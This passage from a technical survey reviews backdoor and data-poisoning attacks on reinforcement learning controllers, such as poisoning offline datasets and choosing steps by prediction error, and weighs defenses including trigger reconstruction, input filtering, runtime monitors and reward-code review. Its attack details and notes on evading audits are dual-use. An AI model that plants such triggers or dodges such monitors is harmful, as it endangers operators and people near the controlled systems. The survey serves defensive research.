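Raising the poisoning rate above 5% helped the attack only slightly. The success rate rose to 88.7% at 10% poisoning and 89.4% at 15%, but at 15% the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of clean trials. The researchers didn't test rates below 5% or give the number of trials, so it is unclear how precise these percentages are.

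The 5% also isn't directly comparable with the budgets of reward-based attacks, because this attack requires influence over the training objective.

### Poisoning a recorded dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, a controller doesn't practice during training but learns its policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, often collected by someone else. Anyone who supplies or edits the dataset can poison it without access to the training computer.

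In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10% of the recorded steps in four datasets, three for simulated robots and one for driving. They first trained a bad policy on the data by having it seek the lowest return. Then, in each step they altered, they added the trigger to the observation, replaced the recorded action with the bad policy's action, and assigned a high reward. If the data came from the warehouse cart, a record of a right turn at the junction might become one in which the cart saw a yellow square, drove into a shelf and earned a high reward.

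The researchers trained controllers on the altered data with nine offline algorithms, and none resisted the attack. Showing the trigger for 20 steps, about 5% of an episode, reduced the average return by 54% to 65% on the robot tasks and by 47% on the driving task. Without the trigger, the return was 3.4% lower on average. Higher poisoning rates reduced normal performance more.

These figures are losses of return, so they don't show whether the controller learned the bad action or the trigger merely confused it.

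Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, cut the altered share to 5% by choosing the steps more carefully. They trained a value network on the clean data and ranked every recorded step by its prediction error:

error = | reward + γ × highest Q in the next state − Q(s, a) |

A large error means the network learned something from the step that it hadn't predicted. At the steps with the largest errors, the attack set one sensor reading to its 95th percentile, a high but ordinary value. The other readings stayed the same, so each reading looked normal on its own, but the combination was unusual. The attack then shifted the recorded action slightly in the direction that lowered its estimated value, and gave it a high reward within the data's range.

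The shift has to be small because offline algorithms avoid actions that the data doesn't contain. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for such actions. If the attacker substituted a very different action, CQL might not learn to take it despite the high reward.

Zhao and colleagues varied only the choice of steps, a test that was missing for BadRL. The table gives the average return with CQL, first without the trigger and then with it at every tenth step.

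| Altered steps | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 3,485 → 2,972 | 4,796 → 3,310 | 1,989 → 1,031 |
| 5% with the largest errors | 3,430 → 452 | 4,726 → 2,873 | 1,941 → 33 |
| Next 5% by error | 3,087 → 1,580 | 4,712 → 3,345 | 1,820 → 47 |
| 10% with the largest errors | 2,382 → 213 | 4,696 → 3,106 | 937 → 34 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the choice of which steps to poison made a very large difference. This is stronger evidence for careful selection than anything in the BadRL experiments. It also suggests that the trigger doesn't work simply by disrupting the robot's control, because controllers poisoned at random steps were given the same trigger and lost much less performance. On HalfCheetah, selection helped only a little. Doubling the share of altered steps to 10% ruined normal performance on Hopper and cut it by almost a third on Walker2d.

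The damage also depends on how often the trigger appears after training. On Walker2d, a trigger at every tenth step reduced the return to 452, but a trigger at every twentieth step reduced it only to 3,166, 8% below normal.

BAFFLE did much worse when Zhao and colleagues tested it than in the original tests. On HalfCheetah, at the same 10% poisoning rate, showing the trigger for 20 steps in a row lowered the return by only about 2.5% with each of the three algorithms they tried. Gong and colleagues had reported an average loss of more than half on each of their robot tasks. The two groups may have used different trigger settings or presented the trigger differently.

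### Why shares of a dataset and of a training run differ

CS-GBA altered 5% of steps and TrojDRL 0.025%, a 200-fold difference, but the number of altered steps differed much less. In a dataset of 1 million steps, 5% is 50,000 steps, only two and a half times the 20,000 that TrojDRL poisoned in its much longer run. The percentages therefore don't show that recorded data is 200 times harder to poison.

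An offline learner also reuses its data more than PPO, which makes a few passes over each batch of experience and then discards it. If an offline learner has 1 million records and makes 1 million updates with 256 steps in each, it uses every record, including the altered ones, about 256 times on average. One altered record can therefore have more influence than one altered step in an online run, although a network probably learns less from 256 copies of the same example than from 256 different ones.

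Forgetting is less of a problem for an attacker who poisons a dataset, because an offline learner normally mixes altered and unaltered records throughout training. But the attacker has to decide on every change before training starts, and so can't watch the trigger's success rate and pause the way SleeperNets does.

The number of altered steps is therefore more informative than the percentage for comparing the two settings, but the same number could still have a different influence in each.

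### Power, traffic, buildings and industrial processes

There is very little evidence about infrastructure. *TooBadRL* cites a 2021 study of planted triggers in controllers meant to ease traffic congestion. None of the experiments above involved a power grid, a building or an industrial process. Like these systems, the simulated robots have continuous actions, but results from them can't establish what poisoning rate an infrastructure controller would need.

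Short operating records would also make the lowest reported percentages hard to interpret. A building controller that adjusts the heating every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions a year. BadRL's rate of 0.003% would mean altering about one of them, and no experiment suggests that one would be enough. At 5%, the attacker would alter about 1,750. If the operators trained the controller in a simulator instead, training could last many millions of steps, and the same percentages would again represent thousands of changes.

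### The main results side by side

The success figures in the table below measure different things. For recorded data they are losses of return, and for continuous actions they depend on the tolerance. A dash means the study didn't give a figure or one can't be calculated from the available figures.

| Attack | Task | What the attacker alters | Poisoning rate | Poisoned steps | Reward change | Result |
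|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Five Atari games | Observations, rewards, sometimes actions | 0.025% | 20,000 | Replaced with +1 or −1 | 99% to 100% success |
| BadRL | Four Atari games | Observations, rewards, actions | 0.002% to 0.003% | – | Bonus equal to the smallest positive reward | 100% success |
| SleeperNets | Bitcoin trading | Stored observations and rewards | 0.0006% | – | No limit | 100% success |
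| Q-Incept | Q\*bert | Stored observations, rewards and actions | 0.03% | About 4,500 | Within the normal range | 98% success |
| Daze | Hopper | Observations, dynamics | 1%, plus 0.3% disrupted | – | None | 94% success |
| UNIDOOR (Ma and colleagues) | 11 control tasks | Observations, rewards, actions | 1.6% to 6.3% in a side test | – | Adjusted during training | 85% success on average |
| *TooBadRL* | Nine control tasks | Observations, rewards, actions | Varies during training | – | Bonus equal to the highest reward seen | 94% success with PPO, 63% with A2C |
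| Floor patch (Huang and colleagues) | Real wheeled robot | Observations, training objective | 5% of the second round | – | None | 84% success with PPO |
| BAFFLE (Gong and colleagues) | Recorded data, three robots and driving | Observations, rewards, actions | 10% of the dataset | – | Replaced with a high reward | Return falls 47% to 65% |
| CS-GBA (Zhao and colleagues) | Recorded data, three robots | Observations, rewards, actions | 5% of the dataset | – | Replaced with a high reward within the data's range | Return falls 39% to 98% with CQL |

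## Can so few changes be detected or made harmless?

Altering very few steps protects an attacker against spot checks, but not against a program that checks every step. Most defense research instead assumes that the user has a finished controller and no record of its training. These defenses often restore normal play after TrojDRL's grey-square attack. They do less well against several later attacks, and researchers have hardly tested them on natural triggers.

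### Sampling steps and recomputing rewards

If an auditor samples n training steps at random and recognizes every poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the fraction of steps that are poisoned. This chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Samples needed | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.025% | 12,000 | 17 hours |
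| BadRL on Breakout | 0.003% | 100,000 | 139 hours |
| SleeperNets on bitcoin trading | 0.0006% | 500,000 | 694 hours |

Real auditors also make mistakes. An auditor who recognizes only a tenth of the poisoned steps needs ten times as many samples. One who wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary steps raises about 1,000 false alarms per million steps, while only six of those million steps carry the trigger at the lowest rate in the table.

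Recomputing every reward can detect even very rare changes. The trainer keeps a trusted copy of the reward function, runs it on each logged state and action, and compares the result with the reward the learner received. A single altered reward among 80 million shows up as a mismatch, and the check only repeats calculations that training has already made. The defense papers don't test this check, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how the attacks work.

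The log has to record the true states and actions before an attacker can reach them, because attacks such as Q-Incept rewrite the stored record. It also has to include everything the reward depends on, which may be more than the controller observes. A program can't recompute rewards that come from human raters. Daze changes no rewards, so it would produce no mismatches. If someone adds a false rule about yellow pallets before the trainer makes the trusted copy, all 200,000 pallet rewards in the log will match those computed from the copy.

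### Searching the training data

The range check described earlier would catch SleeperNets' largest changes no matter how rare they were, but it would miss Q-Incept's. Counting rewards doesn't help much. The warehouse cart collects about 100,000 genuine rewards of 1, so 500 false ones would raise the total by half a percent, which is probably less than the ordinary variation between training runs.

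Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering, a method for image classifiers. The defender records the network's internal responses to its training inputs and sorts them with k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, hoping the poisoned inputs form their own group. At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, the poisoned inputs didn't form a separate group, presumably because one poisoned state in 4,000 has almost no influence on where k-means draws its boundaries. The method also needs the poisoned training data, which a victim who outsourced the training wouldn't have.

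### Reconstructing the trigger

A user who has only the finished controller can try to reconstruct the trigger from it. Neural Cleanse, another method for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that makes the network give the same answer whatever else the image shows. It assumes the planted response is a single action. Kiourti and colleagues found that, for a Breakout controller with one target action, it produced a pattern close to the real grey square. It failed on their untargeted attack, producing four different patterns, one for each action. Cui and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse also failed to locate BadRL's trigger.

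In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues designed a similar search for reinforcement learning, followed by a step that removes the planted response. They assume the defender knows nothing about the attack but has a clean environment, one the attacker can't influence.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, assume the opposite, that the controller is already operating where the attacker can show the trigger and that nobody has a clean environment. They record many runs and fit a model that estimates which steps contributed most to each failure. They then identify the parts of the observation that drove the controller's actions at those steps, and treat whatever these parts have in common as the trigger. They retrain the controller to act well when that pattern is present, while keeping its other behavior close to the original.

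SHINE assumes that there is only one trigger and that a trigger in the image has a fixed shape and position. It works by analyzing recorded failures, so the trigger has to do some harm before the defender can find it.

### Filtering the observations

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes filtering the controller's input while leaving the controller unchanged. The defender collects observations from a clean environment and finds the directions in which they vary. A filter then projects each new observation onto those directions before the controller receives it. In Breakout, for example, the top left corner of the screen looks much the same in every clean image, so the filter removes a square that an attacker puts there.

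This works only if the trigger lies outside the directions in which clean observations vary. Under that assumption, Bharti and colleagues proved that the filtered controller comes within ε of the best possible return after a number of clean steps of the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000. In practice, far fewer steps can be enough. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers for radio networks, normally with 2,048 clean states, and reports 100% recovery with as few as eight.

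Bharti and colleagues' filter worked well on two Atari games, but Cui and colleagues found that it didn't stop BadRL's trigger. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested it on two Breakout triggers. The filter neutralized a white square in the corner but not a missing tile in the wall of bricks, which looks like a normal part of the game. They report that the computation took several days, longer than training the controller.

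### Monitoring the running controller

Vyas and colleagues then tried to detect a natural-looking trigger from the network's internal activity. They again used the LavaWorld task with a cross of lava squares as the trigger. They recorded the normal range of activity for 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger. Their detector flagged an episode when enough readings fell outside that range. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

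That version was the best of 720 combinations of range and threshold. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered episodes for comparing the combinations, and would have to choose by the false alarm rate alone. Even a 3% false alarm rate is a burden when triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, there are about 30 false alarms for each genuine one.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) checks each step as it happens, without access to the controller's weights. It fits a statistical model to 20,000 episodes of the controller's normal behavior. The model's uncertainty rises when the controller does something unlike those episodes, and high uncertainty triggers a warning.

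The detectors were compared by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered step gets a higher warning score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On three Atari games with TrojDRL's attack, PolicyGuard averaged 0.86, SHINE 0.82 and Neural Cleanse 0.71. The best score, 0.90, came from STRIP, an older method that disturbs the input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. STRIP needs the controller's action probabilities, while PolicyGuard needs only the chosen actions.

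PolicyGuard scored almost as well against Q-Incept. On Breakout, it caught 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. If the trigger appeared at 0.5% of steps, then 10,000 steps would produce about 40 correct warnings and 965 false ones. An operator could hardly stop the controller at every warning, though a less disruptive response, such as slowing down, might be acceptable.

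Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector, in two two-player games. The attackers failed to plant the behavior when they poisoned 40% of training or less. At higher rates they succeeded, but normal play got worse and the warning scores rose well above normal.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of each action with its average in clean runs. Yu and colleagues argue that planting a trigger shifts these probabilities slightly even when the trigger is absent. After five unusual steps in a row, the method starts replacing the controller's action, half of the time, with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. The replacement doesn't depend on the current observation, so it should work best when runs unfold in much the same way. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the clean-run baselines may need recalibrating when conditions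 change.

### How much performance the defenses restored

Yu and colleagues compared many of these defenses on controllers poisoned with TrojDRL. The table gives the average Breakout score and, in the last column, the time needed to prepare each defense and play 1,000 episodes, averaged over four single-controller tasks.

| Defense | Score without the trigger | Score with the trigger | Total time |
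|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 14 minutes |
| Further training | 435 | 309 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 | 23 | – |
| STRIP | 477 | 445 | – |
| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | 212 | 221 | 2.2 hours |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 6.8 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 35 minutes |

The four best defenses restored about 90% or more of the normal score when the trigger was present. The standard deviations of their scores all exceed 100 points, so their ranking is uncertain. Further training, with no attempt to find the trigger, recovered two thirds of the lost score on Breakout and all of it on Space Invaders.

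Projection halved the controller's normal score here, but it did much better on Breakout in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026). That controller scored 22.9 without the trigger and 16.3 with it, and projection raised the score with the trigger to 21.5. The reported score for projection without the trigger is identical to two decimal places, so both figures may come from a single set of runs.

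Some defenses recovered less of the lost performance when the attack kept its reward changes within the normal range. SHINE's share fell from 107% to 72% and BIRD's from 88% to 64%, while BehaviorGuard's stayed above 100%. Yu and colleagues explain that such attacks suppress the reward anomalies that SHINE and BIRD rely on. This explanation is incomplete, because both defenses examine the finished controller and never inspect the training rewards.

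In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues tested SHINE and BIRD on their own attack, which edits the weights of a trained controller. After treatment with SHINE, controllers poisoned with TrojDRL averaged 20.9 points on Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, while those with edited weights averaged −20.4. With BIRD, the averages were 20.0 and −19.9. A defense that works on TrojDRL may therefore fail on a trigger planted in another way.

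SHINE's published results may also be hard to repeat. Chen and colleagues used the official code and exchanged emails with SHINE's first author, but could not reach the reported performance.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

Plan2Cleanse searches for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender can run the controller in a simulator without seeing its weights or training data. A tree search, like those in chess programs, tries sequences of an opponent's moves and concentrates on the ones that most reduce the controller's return. Plan2Cleanse then replays the best candidates to confirm that they reliably cause failure.

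Most of the tests used triggers made of an opponent's moves. The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an older method that trains a second controller to provoke failures.

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant race | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Radio network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
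| Radio network, trigger sometimes works | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Radio network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search found no triggers in controllers without planted behavior. Random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse on the Ant race, so that task is a weak test of a search method. Chen and colleagues warn that the search can't cover every possibility and may miss rare triggers.

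Once the defender knows the trigger, Plan2Cleanse watches for it and plans a replacement action in the simulator. With the trigger present, this raised the Humanoid controller's win rate from 35% to 53%, above the 47% of an unpoisoned controller. On the Ant race, Plan2Cleanse reached a win rate of only 31%, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the controller. Planning each replacement took about 2,000 simulated steps in these races and 50 steps, or 26 milliseconds, on the radio network.

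These results provide little evidence about poisoning rates. In the races, the planted behavior came from training one network to imitate both winning and losing play, so the attackers did not need to alter rewards.

### When only the reward has changed

A natural trigger adds no foreign pattern to the image, so a projection filter would leave the warehouse's yellow pallets in place. The monitoring methods have a related problem. If the defender records the cart's normal behavior in a warehouse with pallets, the baseline will include its left turns at pallets, and the monitor will treat them as normal. The LavaWorld detector did recognize a natural-looking trigger, but its baseline came from episodes without that trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't leave it out. BehaviorGuard could avoid this problem if its baseline came from a second controller trained with unaltered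 rewards.

Neural Cleanse might still find a yellow patch that makes the cart turn left, since a pattern that occurs naturally in the environment can also control the network. It is less suited to triggers that aren't a small pattern in one place, such as two blocks at certain angles to a car.

SHINE and Plan2Cleanse are better candidates because both start from bad outcomes. SHINE would need runs in which a pallet led to a failure, and Plan2Cleanse would need a simulator in which the search could put pallets in the cart's way. Neither paper reports such a test.

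Both methods normally use the reward to recognize a failure. If someone has tampered with the reward function, a left turn at a pallet would earn a high score and look like a success. The defender therefore needs a measure that is independent of the reward, such as collisions or completed deliveries. Chen and colleagues let the defender replace the reward with a rule, such as counting a walking robot's fall as a failure.

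Ordinary testing is more useful against natural triggers than against inserted ones, because a natural trigger can appear in tests too. If the cart meets a pallet in 0.01% of steps and the steps are treated as independent, the 3/p rule gives a 95% chance of at least one pallet in 30,000 test steps. The tester still has to notice what the cart does there. A few bad turns hardly affect the average return, so counting collisions would be more informative.

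Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, try to limit the harm without finding a trigger. Their method allows for the possibility that the observed rewards are false and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return under the true rewards. They prove lower bounds on that return. The approach suits reward-only attacks, but a guarantee about total return, like the attackers' guarantees, still permits a wrong action in a rare state.

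### Reviewing the reward code

A false rule in a reward function might affect only one step in 10,000 in the training log but be one line in a hundred of the source code. Someone who reads the whole function will come across it.

The reviewer also has to recognize that the rule is harmful. Reward functions often contain special cases, because designers add bonuses and penalties to encourage particular behavior. The reviewer needs to know the purpose of each special case, and a wrong rule could be either sabotage or a mistake. The defense papers don't measure how often reviewers notice such rules.

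Besides reading the reward function, a team can test it by having two people write it separately from the same specification. A program then compares their results on many states, including unusual ones that the simulator rarely produces. Unlike recomputing rewards from a trusted copy, this can expose a rule that was wrong from the start. It works only if some test states meet the rule's condition and the two people haven't made the same error.

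Version control, which records every change to a set of files, shows what changed, when, and from whose account. With a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a trainer can also confirm that the code in use is the code that reviewers approved. But these records can't prove that the approved code is correct or that the owner of the account made the change. They also cover only the files under version control, so a clean history for the reward function doesn't rule out changes to the simulator, the training libraries or the stored data.

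In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues replaced one component of a training library and left the user's own code alone. The trigger's success rate ranged from 23% on Space Invaders to 100% on Beam Rider. They argue, but did not test, that retraining wouldn't remove the behavior while the component remained in place. The same should hold for a tampered reward function. Retraining a suspect controller without first repairing the code will probably teach it the same response again.
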